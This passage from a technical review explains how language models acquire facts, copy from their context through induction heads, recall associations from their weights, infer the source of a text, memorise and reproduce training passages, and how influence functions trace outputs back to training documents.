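But the models still learned many of the facts without these documents. Their accuracy stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above what they would have scored by always giving the most common answer. It fell to that level only when Nadkarni and colleagues replaced every document that mentions either the subject or the answer. These made up 17–44% of the batch. The experiment covered only a short stretch of training, so the models may have seen the same facts earlier. They may also have pieced the facts together from documents that mention only the subject or only the answer.

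Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, trained a model with 572 million weights on several versions of a Persian corpus. The model had no previous training on Persian, so it could not have already seen the facts in that language. They tested it on 500 facts, each with five similar options, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

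| Persian training text | Correct answers in Persian |
|---|---|
| None | 26.0% |
| Full corpus | 46.6% |
| Without 7.8% of the text, chosen at random from sentences about other things | 47.2% |
| Without sentences that mention both subject and answer (0.6% of the text) | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence that mentions the subject (8.5% of the text) | 32.4% |

The random deletion did no harm, so the losses in the last two rows come from which sentences were missing, not how many. Less than half of the effect disappeared when only the sentences containing both names were deleted. Oji and colleagues suggest that the model learned the rest from neighbouring sentences, such as one that names a scientist and a later one that names the city where "she" died. As with the months of the year, deleting the direct statements left other text with the same information.

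Even without any Persian sentence about the subject, the model did somewhat better than before it had any Persian training. Part of this improvement comes from English. Of the facts it got right in English, the model also got 46–51% right in Persian when the English corpus mentioned the subject between 100,000 and 10 million times. When the corpus mentioned the subject fewer than 1,000 times, the model did little better than with no Persian training. This supports the idea that models can recall rare facts by way of English, but it also suggests that such recall is unreliable, at least for a small model and two languages with different scripts.

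Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, replaced names throughout the corpus with labels such as PERSON184. Each label stayed the same within a document but had no fixed meaning across documents, so nothing linked facts about the same person in different documents. On a test of factual recall, a model with 1.7 billion weights scored 34.7% after training on ordinary text and 3.9% after training on the anonymised version.

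The test itself partly causes this drop, because Cohen and colleagues anonymised the questions too, and nobody could say where PERSON184 was born without knowing who that was. The scores are more informative for prompts that included a passage with the answer. On those, the anonymised model scored 48.5% and the ordinary one 43.2%, so learning to find facts in a text did not depend on having stored them.

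## How does a model answer a prompt that was never in its data?

The model trained on anonymised text could still find answers in new passages, so its weights must contain general procedures as well as specific associations. Most prompts longer than a few words are new to a model, so nearly every answer depends on such procedures. The best understood are copying from earlier in the prompt, recalling facts linked to something in it, and inferring what kind of text the prompt comes from.

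### Copying from the prompt

Suppose a story introduces a character called Priya Vance and uses "Priya" again a page later. "Vance" is then a good guess for the next token, even if the full name never appeared in the training data. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains how a transformer can make this guess with two attention heads in different layers.

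An attention head compares a vector computed from the current position, the query, with a vector computed from each position it can attend to, the key. The inner products of the query with the keys are scores, and a softmax turns them into attention weights. The copying then works as follows:

1. In an earlier layer, a "previous-token head" attends to the position just before each token. At the first "Vance", it adds information about "Priya" to the vector, which now represents "Vance, preceded by Priya".
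2. In a later layer, the second "Priya" produces a query that matches the key of any token preceded by "Priya". The first "Vance" has such a key, so it gets most of the attention.
3. The later head copies the identity of the token it attends to into the current vector, which raises the logit of "Vance".

Researchers call the later head an induction head. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that it depends on the earlier head because the first "Vance" and the second "Priya" initially have no information in common. The match can be very selective. In a context of 1,000 tokens, if one position's score is 8 higher than all the others, the softmax gives it about 75% of the attention.

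The procedure works for any pair of tokens, so Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by testing models on random tokens repeated in the same order. No table of n-grams could predict the repeated tokens.

### Why repetition makes copying worthwhile

Suppose a model without induction heads gives "Vance" a probability of 0.001 after "Priya", and copying raises this to 0.8. When "Vance" does come next, the loss falls from 6.91 to 0.22. When another word comes next, the loss rises by 1.61 if copying cuts that word's probability to a fifth. Copying this strongly therefore lowers the average loss only if "Vance" follows "Priya" again more than about 19% of the time.

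Training text repeats itself often enough to teach a model to copy. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, counted repeated pairs in 41.7 billion tokens of training text and found that 31.7% of the tokens completed a pair that had already occurred in the same context. Each particular pair may be rare, but the repeats all push the same attention heads toward copying, and together they provide a strong and steady training signal.

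In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) tested which properties of the training data affect whether induction heads form. They trained small GPT-2 models on text sampled from natural bigram frequencies, and varied how often a token recurred and how reliably the same token followed it each time. When the same token followed only 10% of the time, no induction heads formed, however often tokens recurred. In separate runs on natural text, none formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, which contain few repeats.

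They also found a formula for when induction heads emerge:

training tokens ≈ e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38,

where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is their length in tokens. For 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, this gives about 0.8 billion tokens, a very early point in a run of trillions. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion weights.

### How much does copying explain?

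In-context learning is a model's ability to improve its predictions using the text in its context, without changing its weights. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, including ones that match similar rather than identical tokens, account for most of this ability. In their models, the benefit of a longer context rose suddenly just as induction heads formed. Removing the heads greatly reduced this benefit in small models, but the evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

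Later experiments support the narrower claim that some models rely on induction heads to predict artificial sequences. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing these heads from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights reduced their accuracy on such sequences to chance, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect. But copying is the obvious way to predict these sequences, so the result does not show that other tasks require copying.

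To test other tasks, Şahin and colleagues trained two models with about a billion weights each on the same text, but excluded from one model's loss every token that completed a repeated pair. They then compared the models on copying and on 34 tasks that require producing something new, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing other countries paired with their capitals.

| Test | Ordinary training | No loss on repeated pairs |
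|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated random sequence, early in training | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| 34 non-copying tasks, end of training | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same tasks, with the answer never among the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Leaving out the same number of random tokens hardly affected copying (93.5%), so the model learns to copy from the repeated pairs. Performance on the non-copying tasks did not get worse overall, and the changed model did better when the examples could not contain the answer. The changed model still had a few weak induction heads, so the experiment does not prove that in-context learning can happen without them. But the results make it unlikely that most in-context learning develops from literal copying.

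A model can also copy a meaning instead of a token. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found attention heads that copy whole words as units and help translate single words. When they removed the heads that copy individual tokens, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated exactly.

### Recalling facts from the weights

If the prompt does not contain "Cairo", the model has to get it from the weights. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) describes the feed-forward part of each layer as a store of associations. Leaving out constants, its output is

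FF(x) = Σ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ,

where x is the incoming vector, the keys kᵢ are the rows of the first weight matrix and the values vᵢ are the rows of the second. The function f sets negative numbers to zero. Each key detects a pattern in x, and its value is what the layer adds when the pattern is present. Unlike the keys in attention, which the model computes from the prompt, these keys are weights, so they stay the same from prompt to prompt.

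Suppose x has two entries, with (1, 0) standing for Dallas and (0, 1) for Oakland. The key (1, 0) has a value that points towards "Texas", and the key (0, 1) has a value that points towards "California". A new sentence about Dallas produces the vector (0.9, 0.1), whose inner products with the two keys are 0.9 and 0.1. If the layer subtracts 0.2 from each, leaving 0.7 and −0.1, f keeps the 0.7 and turns the −0.1 into 0. The layer then adds 0.7 times the "Texas" value and none of the "California" value. This works for a sentence that matches nothing in the corpus, as long as its vector points in nearly the same direction as the key.

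Gradient descent is well suited to building such a store. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) describes an associative memory as a sum of matrices, each the product of a value and a key. The update to the output matrix, −η(p − y)hᵀ, has this form, with the hidden vector h as the key and the negative of the prediction error as the value. The association runs from the context to the token that followed, which is consistent with the reversal curse.

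A memory of this kind can also hold frequencies. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) gives a formula for a matrix that stores the logarithm of every bigram probability. If the embeddings are nearly at right angles, multiplying the matrix by the embedding of "is" picks out the entries for "is". In the toy corpus these are log 0.7, log 0.2 and log 0.1, which the softmax turns back into 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

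Real layers are much harder to interpret. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that a layer typically has four times as many keys as its hidden vector has entries, and a single key often responds to several unrelated things.

### A question that needs two facts

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might have retrieved two facts in turn, that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas.

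To make the model easier to interpret, the researchers trained a replacement for its feed-forward layers. The replacement has 30 million "features", each active on few inputs, and many correspond to a recognisable concept. For this prompt, they calculated how strongly the active features affected each other and the answer. One path led from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas and "capital" to Austin. Another led directly from Dallas to Austin.

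They then changed the features in the original model:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | The "Texas" features weaken, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model gives an answer that is not a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The last result is the most informative because the prompt still mentioned Dallas. A model that relied on a memorised sentence about Dallas should still have answered "Austin". The intermediate step must therefore have had a strong effect on the answer, even though the shortcut also contributed.

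Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are drawn from those successes. The replacement model is an imperfect copy of the original, so the interventions on the original model are an important check on the results. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it does not explain why the model moved information between these particular words.

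A model also cannot always combine two facts it has stored. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), fine-tuned models recalled pairs of invented facts perfectly but did no better than chance at combining them without written reasoning. They could succeed when one of the two facts was real. Newer models do much better with real facts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step ones without writing out any steps. One example asks which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death.

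Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small models from scratch to answer questions with two to four steps without writing out the steps. The number of layers the models needed grew linearly with the number of steps, but the amount of training data grew exponentially. Written reasoning avoids much of this growth. Once "Texas" is in the context, the model needs only one more lookup to find the capital.

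### Inferring the source

A prompt also contains clues about what kind of text it is. If a corpus mixes several sources, the probability of the next token is

p(next | prompt) = Σ p(next | source, prompt) × p(source | prompt),

where the sum runs over all the sources. A "source" can be any hidden property that affects the words, such as a genre, a language, a task or the character who is speaking. By Bayes' rule, p(source | prompt) is proportional to p(prompt | source) × p(source).

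In the toy corpus, four of the ten sentences come from weather reports and six from children's stories. Suppose a new prompt puts "winds from the north" before "the sky is", and this phrase is four times as likely in a weather report as in a story. The weights for the two sources are 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the probability that the prompt comes from a weather report is 1.6/2.2, or 0.727. "Grey" comes next in half of the weather-report sentences and in none of the story sentences, so its probability rises from 0.20 to 0.364.

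More clues of the same strength, if they are independent within each source, multiply the odds by four each time.

| Clues | Weather report | "blue" | "grey" | "green" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.727 | 0.591 | 0.364 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 0.914 | 0.529 | 0.457 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 0.977 | 0.508 | 0.489 | 0.004 |

These are the correct conditional probabilities for a corpus made this way, so training rewards a model for inferring the source even though the data doesn't label it.

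*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea to explain how models learn a task from examples. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 continues with "Polish". The paper treats the examples as evidence about a hidden "concept", here a type of biography that gives a nationality after a name. Ordinary biographies do not jump from one person's nationality to the next person's name, so the prompt as a whole is unlike the training text.

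They prove that the model can still answer correctly despite this mismatch. As the number of examples n grows, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one changes roughly as exp(nr). The rate r is negative if each example provides more evidence for the right concept than the unnatural joins between examples can cancel. The wrong concept's relative weight then shrinks toward zero, and the model's most probable answer is correct. The proof assumes that the model fits its training distribution exactly and that the right concept is one of those in the training data.

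Xie and colleagues tested the theory on about ten million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with more examples and with longer ones. In-context learning failed when the training text had only one concept, or when the prompts used concepts that were not in it.

### When models memorise tasks

The failure on new concepts raises the question of whether a model can only choose among tasks it has already seen. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found that the answer depends on the training. In one experiment, small transformers saw balls drawn from an urn and predicted the next one. The researchers varied the number of urns in the training data and compared each model with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor works out which training urn the balls probably came from. The generalising predictor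 assumes the urn could hold any mix of balls.

Suppose the training data has two urns, one with 80% red balls and one with 20%, and the model then sees 60 red balls and 40 blue ones from a new urn. The memorising predictor assigns almost all its probability to the first urn, so it gives red a probability of 0.80. The generalising predictor adds one to each count and gives 61/102, or about 0.60. Both follow Bayes' rule, but with different assumptions about which urns are possible.

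With few urns, the transformers behaved like the memorising predictor, and with many, like the generalising one. At intermediate numbers, they generalised at first and memorised later. Models with wider feed-forward layers memorised more. The same pattern appeared in regression and classification tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues explain it with the formula

log odds of memorising = γN^(1−α) ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β,

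where N is the number of training steps and D the number of tasks. ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks, and the last term is a penalty for its greater complexity. The advantage in loss counts for more as training goes on, but each additional task makes memorising more complex.

After fitting only α, β and γ, the researchers predicted the transformers' outputs very accurately, including in conditions not used for the fit. They suggest that generalisation may last indefinitely when there are so many tasks that both predictors give almost the same answers. Pretraining corpora are very diverse, which should favour generalisation, but the experiments used small models and artificial tasks with only two plausible strategies.

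### How Bayesian are large models?

Large pretrained models come close to Bayesian predictions in some simple settings. *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5 models on random sequences of zeros and ones. After 256 symbols, the 14-billion-weight model's predictions, mixed with 1% of a uniform guess, had a log loss only 0.011 bits per symbol higher than that of the ideal Bayesian predictions. They were also closer to the Bayesian predictions than to the raw frequencies, especially in short sequences. These results don't show how the model calculates its predictions, since counting symbols and adding a small constant to each count gives the same predictions as the Bayesian method.

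Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues found that a Bayesian model of accumulating evidence predicted Llama-3.1-8B's answers with a correlation of 0.98 (*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, 2025).

The claim that models perform exact Bayesian inference is much stronger, and the evidence is against it. Under exact inference, the order of the examples should not affect the prediction if that order carries no information, but Chlon and colleagues found that it does. They argue that the useful question is how much loss this sensitivity to order adds.

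Bayesian beliefs should also not drift in a predictable direction. Suppose a text has a 0.4 probability of being a weather report and is otherwise a story, and "winds from the north" occurs in 80% of weather reports and 20% of stories. The probability of a weather report rises to 0.727 if the phrase occurs and falls to 0.143 if it does not. Weighted by how likely each case is, these average to the original 0.4. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the context. The model's average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Settling is necessary for Bayesian consistency but does not prove it.

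*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update beliefs in context, across a range of problems. This is evidence against relying on models to reason about evidence. It is weaker evidence against the idea that pretraining teaches models to infer sources, because the best predictor of human text may get a probability problem wrong. *Position* (2026), a paper on systems of AI agents, points out that the correct Bayesian answer for a pretrained model is often unclear. Nobody can list the sources in a real corpus or their probabilities. The idea therefore works best as an approximation, and researchers can test it properly only where they control the training data.

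### Reflecting the data without matching a document

A model can use all of these procedures to answer a single prompt. Suppose the prompt begins a weather report for an invented seaside town near Dallas. The model can copy the town's name from the prompt, recall that Dallas is in Texas, and infer that short sentences about wind and rain should follow. It may also place the town on a coast hundreds of miles away, or write as if Dallas had a coast. The model can produce this report and its mistakes even if no document in the corpus contains them.

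In the toy example, the 36.4% for "grey" after "winds from the north" also comes from the corpus, but only through a calculation that combines several frequencies. An output can reflect the data in this way even when nothing like it appears in the corpus.

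## When does a model repeat its training text?

A model sometimes outputs a passage that appears word for word in its training data, but this does not prove that its weights hold a copy. For example, a model asked for 2 to the power of 100 may give the same 31 digits as a training document because it can do the arithmetic. To distinguish memorization from cases like this, researchers measure how much information the weights hold about a particular text beyond what they hold about text in general.

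### Memorisation in bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, use compression for this. A program that has a model's probabilities can encode a text x in about −log₂ p(x) bits, so a text that the model predicts well needs a short code. This is the usual loss in different units, with 1 nat equal to 1.44 bits. They compare the trained model with a reference model, which represents general knowledge of that kind of text:

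memorised bits = log₂ [max(p(x), r(x)) / r(x)],

where r(x) is the reference model's probability. If the reference needs 150 bits for a 50-token passage and the trained model needs only 10, the trained model has memorised 140 bits of it. Savings that the reference also achieves count as generalisation.

For ordinary text, the measured amount of memorization depends on the reference model chosen for comparison. Random strings avoid this problem because the best possible reference is a uniform guess. Morris and colleagues drew each token from 2,048 equally likely ones, so a token carries 11 bits and a string of 64 tokens carries 704. One string gives no information about another, so a trained model can encode a string in fewer bits only if it has stored information about that string.

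In experiments, GPT-style models with about 100,000 to 20 million weights memorised small datasets completely. With larger datasets, the total number of stored bits levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Training in 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra precision added no storage capacity. These figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the weights that store the most.

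### What a billion weights can hold

At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with a billion weights can store 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes. That is enough for about 5.1 million of the random strings. Ordinary text is more predictable, so it takes less space. If the reference needs 3 bits per token, the model could store 1.2 billion tokens word for word by using its whole capacity.

If its corpus has 100 billion tokens, the model can store at most 1.2% of the text. If it spread its capacity evenly, each 50-token passage would get 1.8 of the 150 bits required to store it fully. This would make the passage about 3.5 times as probable as under the reference, but the model would still almost never produce it. A model trained on this much text can reproduce passages only if it stores some far more completely than others.

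### Why the constant varies

The number of bits stored per weight varies between transformers. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, took the same approach with another family of transformers and found 0.785 bits per weight rather than 3.6. At the lower figure, the billion-weight model could store only 0.26% of its corpus.

Song and Ye's models were tiny, with roughly 5,500 to 21,000 weights. Each example had four random tokens and one random label, and only the label counted towards the score. They also trained the models with dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network, and with strong weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every step. Any of these differences could lower the figure, but they did not test which ones did.

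*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) shows how much such details matter. Tan, Du and Feng trained small models on random strings, either changing all the weights or adding a LoRA adapter, a small set of new weights trained while the original ones stay fixed.

| Setup | Bits per trained weight |
|---|---|
| All weights, 16,000 steps | 3.04 |
| All weights, 256,000 steps | 3.95 |
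| Adapter on feed-forward parts, 256,000 steps | 3.06 |
| Adapter on attention, 256,000 steps | 2.03 |

The two adapters had almost the same number of weights. In another test, an adapter on a network with random weights stored only 0.71 bits per weight. The random network's largest possible logit was about 3.8, with the other 2,047 logits near zero, so the softmax could not give any token a probability above about 2%. Adding one trainable number that multiplied all the logits raised storage to 3.23 bits per weight. Strong weight decay may also limit storage, since it tends to keep logits small.

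Capacity also depends on the kind of information stored. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares the 3.6-bit figure with an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per weight for artificial facts. A capacity calculation for a commercial model is therefore rough, perhaps several times too high or too low.

### From memorising to generalising

Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment using web text with all duplicates removed. Memorisation rose with the size of the dataset until it reached the model's capacity. Beyond that point, the model memorised less and less of any particular text. Its loss on new text rose as the dataset approached the model's capacity, then fell quickly once the dataset exceeded it, a pattern called double descent. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room for every text has to store what the texts share, which also helps it predict new ones.

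An and Huang (2026), in *Exact theory of next-token prediction*, derive such a peak mathematically for a much simpler model, a single attention layer without the softmax. The model has D adjustable weights and learns from P examples, each with a context of N random tokens. Each example supplies N equations, so there are P × N equations for D unknowns. If the training answers contain noise, the test error peaks where

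P × N = D.

With 500 weights and contexts of 10 tokens, this happens at 50 examples. At that point the equations determine all the weights, so the model has to fit the noise exactly. More examples let the noise average out. Near the peak, the error grows in proportion to 1/|1 − PN/D|, so it is about ten times as large 1% away from the peak as 10% away. In the theory, any penalty on large weights stops the error from becoming infinite, and without noise there is no peak. The theory supports the link between a full model and poor predictions, but it is based on the number of equations instead of bits, and it does not predict where a real language model's error would peak.

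A model can also generalise long before it has used up its capacity to memorise. Song and Ye trained transformers on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around at a prime. Some small models learned the general rule without first memorising every training answer, although they had enough estimated capacity to do so. Larger models memorised the answers first and learned the rule later, a delay known as grokking.

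Song and Ye explain this by learning speed. They measured how long each model took to memorise an equal amount of random data and how long it took to learn division. As model size increased, memorising sped up more than learning the rule did. Across ten primes, the model size at which the two times were equal closely tracked the size at which the delay began (rank correlation 0.988), although it was typically about 48% larger. So limited capacity can push a model towards general patterns, but a model may also learn a pattern because that is faster than memorising the individual examples.

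### Measuring recall of whole books

The average passage in a large corpus should leave little trace in the weights. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) looked for exceptions in 14 models, using 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers had used for training. Half of the 200 were chosen at random.

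Researchers gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated p, the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. Because p is the product of the 50 token probabilities, they could calculate it in one run of the model, without sampling. They repeated this every ten characters through each book, which gives about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, or one success in a thousand attempts, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token.

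The table gives the share of each book covered by continuations at or above three higher thresholds.

| Model | Book | p ≥ 1% | p ≥ 10% | p ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

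Cooper and colleagues could extract almost none of the text of most books from most models. Llama 3.1 70B was the main exception. They could extract only about 0.6% of random Books3 passages from it, but nearly all of *Harry Potter* and George Orwell's *1984*. Given only the opening words of *Harry Potter*, the model generated a nearly exact copy of the whole book.

These results depend on the length of the prompt. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. Low coverage with short prompts therefore does not show that a model has stored little of a book. But for some other books, large parts were not extracted even with the longest prompts.

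### Duplication, size and distinctive wording

Famous books have more copies, reviews and quotations online, which probably explains much of the variation. The models that had memorised little else of *Beloved* still reproduced two of its most quoted passages. The 2025 survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* describes an experiment in which models trained on the original data generated ten times as much memorised text as models trained on the data with duplicates removed. It also reports that memorisation increases more than proportionally with the number of copies.

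A long passage needs a high probability at every token, which helps to explain this.

| Probability of each token | Probability of 50 tokens in a row |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.001% |
| 0.90 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 7.7% |
| 0.99 | 60.5% |

Each additional copy of a passage in the training data makes each of its tokens a little more probable given the ones before it. These small increases multiply over the length of the passage, so a passage that the model almost never produces can become one that it produces often.

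Popular books may differ from obscure ones in other ways, so the best evidence on duplication comes from experiments that assign the number of copies at random. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into a corpus between 0 and 256 times. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion weights on 100 or 500 billion tokens. Memorisation depended on a text's frequency relative to the size of the corpus, so the same number of copies had less effect in the larger corpus. In further runs that inserted the texts at different stages of training, models could forget texts that did not appear again, as they can with single facts.

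Larger models usually memorise more, but size alone does not determine how much. For example, 49.1% of *The Alchemist* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 5.8% from Qwen 2.5 72B, though Qwen's developer has not said whether the model was trained on Books3. Every generation of Llama did train on Books3, and newer versions usually memorised more of a book than older ones of similar size, so other training choices must matter as well.

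Distinctive wording also makes a text easier to memorise. In a model that Morris and colleagues trained on mostly English text without duplicates, the texts with the rarest words were typically the most memorised. Of the twenty most memorised texts, 17 contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. This follows partly from how memorisation is defined, because a text that a reference model predicts badly has more bits left to memorise. But the definition doesn't explain why the model could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from a single token.

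This result seems to conflict with *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025), which argues that exact recall usually requires repetition and that text seen fewer than four times poses little risk. The difference is probably in the training. Morris and colleagues trained small models on small datasets over many passes, so a text with one copy in the dataset still affected the weights many times, rather than only once as in a single pass over a large corpus.

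### Telling recall from coincidence

Exact matches can also occur without memorisation. As Morris and colleagues made their deduplicated dataset larger, the share of training texts that a model could complete exactly fell until it matched the share for texts the model had never seen. They attribute the remaining matches to generalisation. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found that many of the documents a small OLMo model could continue exactly were software licences. It also cites evidence that models can complete some texts that never appeared verbatim in their training data.

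Cooper and colleagues therefore ran their test on books published after the Llama models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no continuation had a probability above 10⁻¹⁵, one trillionth of their threshold. This is strong evidence that the long matches from older books came from memorisation. However, a match alone cannot show whether the model learned a passage from the book itself or from quotations elsewhere.

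Shorter matches are much weaker evidence of memorisation. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) criticises the paper *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* for reporting that models had memorised up to 85–90% of some books. That paper counted matches as short as five words, while the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Its prompts also contained names, events and phrases from the passages, so a model could have reassembled some matches from the prompt. For 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the paper reported that matches covered 20–51% of the book, though no single output contained a match longer than 20 words. Cooper does not dispute the paper's longer matches, some of which ran to hundreds of words, and notes that researchers have recovered long passages from deployed commercial systems.

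Cooper also separates three claims that people often confuse. Memorisation means that the weights hold a text in some form, and extraction means that the model actually outputs it. The third claim, which matters in copyright law, is that the output could replace the original for a reader. Scattered fragments are a poor substitute for a book if the reader needs the book to put them in order, even if every fragment is genuine.

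Requiring an exact match undercounts repetition, because one changed comma disqualifies a passage. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) added up the probabilities of continuations that differ from the original by only a few tokens. For OLMo 2 32B, this raised the share of extractable Wikipedia passages from 1.42% to 2.57%. Some passages that the model would never have reproduced exactly had a more than 85% chance of appearing with small changes.

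## Can an output be traced to the documents that caused it?

Most outputs don't match any document word for word, so a text search cannot show where they came from. To find out whether a document caused an output, researchers ask what the model would have produced if the document had not been in the corpus.

The direct test is to retrain the model without a document and compare the two models' losses on the output. If the loss is higher without the document, the document supported the output. This takes a full training run for every document. Influence functions, a tool from statistics, instead use the trained model to estimate the change in loss without retraining.

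### The influence formula

Suppose training has reached the weights at which the average loss over n examples is lowest. The average gradient there is zero. Without example z, the gradients of the other examples no longer cancel out, so the minimum moves a little. The loss on a query z′, which is a prompt together with an output, then changes by approximately

(1/n) ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Each factor describes part of the change:

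- The example gradient, ∇L(z), is the direction that raises the loss on z fastest. Without z in the data, the other examples push the weights that way.
- H is the Hessian, which records how the gradient of the average loss changes as the weights change. Where the loss curves steeply, the other examples hold the weights in place. Where it is flat, the same push moves them much further. The inverse, H⁻¹, converts the push into a movement.
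- The query gradient, ∇L(z′), shows how much this movement raises or lowers the loss on the output.

Without the Hessian, the formula is an inner product of two gradients, much like an entry in the neural tangent kernel.

Suppose a model of the toy corpus has only three weights, the logits of "blue", "grey" and "green", and training has made its probabilities match the corpus frequencies of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The query is "blue" after "the sky is".

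| Sentence removed | Exact change in loss | Influence estimate | Estimate without the Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| One "blue" | +0.049 | +0.043 | +0.014 |
| One "grey" | −0.105 | −0.100 | −0.036 |
| The "green" | −0.105 | −0.100 | −0.026 |

The influence estimates are close to the actual effects of removing a sentence, even though each one is a tenth of the data. Removing the "grey" sentence has exactly the same effect on "blue" as removing the "green" one, but estimates made without the Hessian give the "grey" sentence more influence.

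### Approximating the Hessian

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so for a network with 125 million weights it has about 16 quadrillion entries. Each example's gradient is also as large as the model itself. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, compress the gradient of each weight matrix to 64 by 64 numbers using random matrices, which roughly preserves inner products. They also scale the gradients to a fixed length so that a few very large ones don't dominate. They compare three methods, which replace the Hessian in different ways:

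- Gradient similarity (GradSim) leaves it out, as in the last column of the table.
- TrackStar estimates it from the products of the compressed gradients with themselves. This gives less weight to directions that many examples share.
- K-FAC approximates the curvature separately for each weight matrix, using one small matrix for the layer's inputs and another for the gradients at its outputs. For a weight matrix of 1,024 by 4,096, this replaces 17.6 trillion entries with about 18 million. It assumes that the inputs and gradients are independent and that layers do not interact.

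### A test with known causes

In an ordinary corpus, nobody knows which documents caused an output, so a plausible list of influential documents is weak evidence that an attribution method works. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore created cases where they knew the cause. They chose a grammatical pattern and trained two GPT-2-style models, one on the full corpus and one on the corpus without the sentences that contain the pattern. If only the first model learns the pattern, the removed sentences are very probably responsible. They then checked whether each method ranked those sentences highly.

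They did this with corpora of 68 million, 130 million, 1.3 billion and 5.6 billion tokens, and tested the models on pairs of sentences, only one of which is grammatical. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would be right half the time. The accuracies below are for the largest corpus.

| Pattern | Example pair | Full corpus | Filtered corpus |
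|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | "There are few cars" / "There are all cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% |
| Reflexives | "The boy hurt himself" / "The boy hurt herself" | 75.0% | 49.9% |
| Question word order | "Which girls ran?" / "Which ran girls?" | 58.7% | 44.5% |
| Negative polarity items | "I'm not playing anymore" / "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% |

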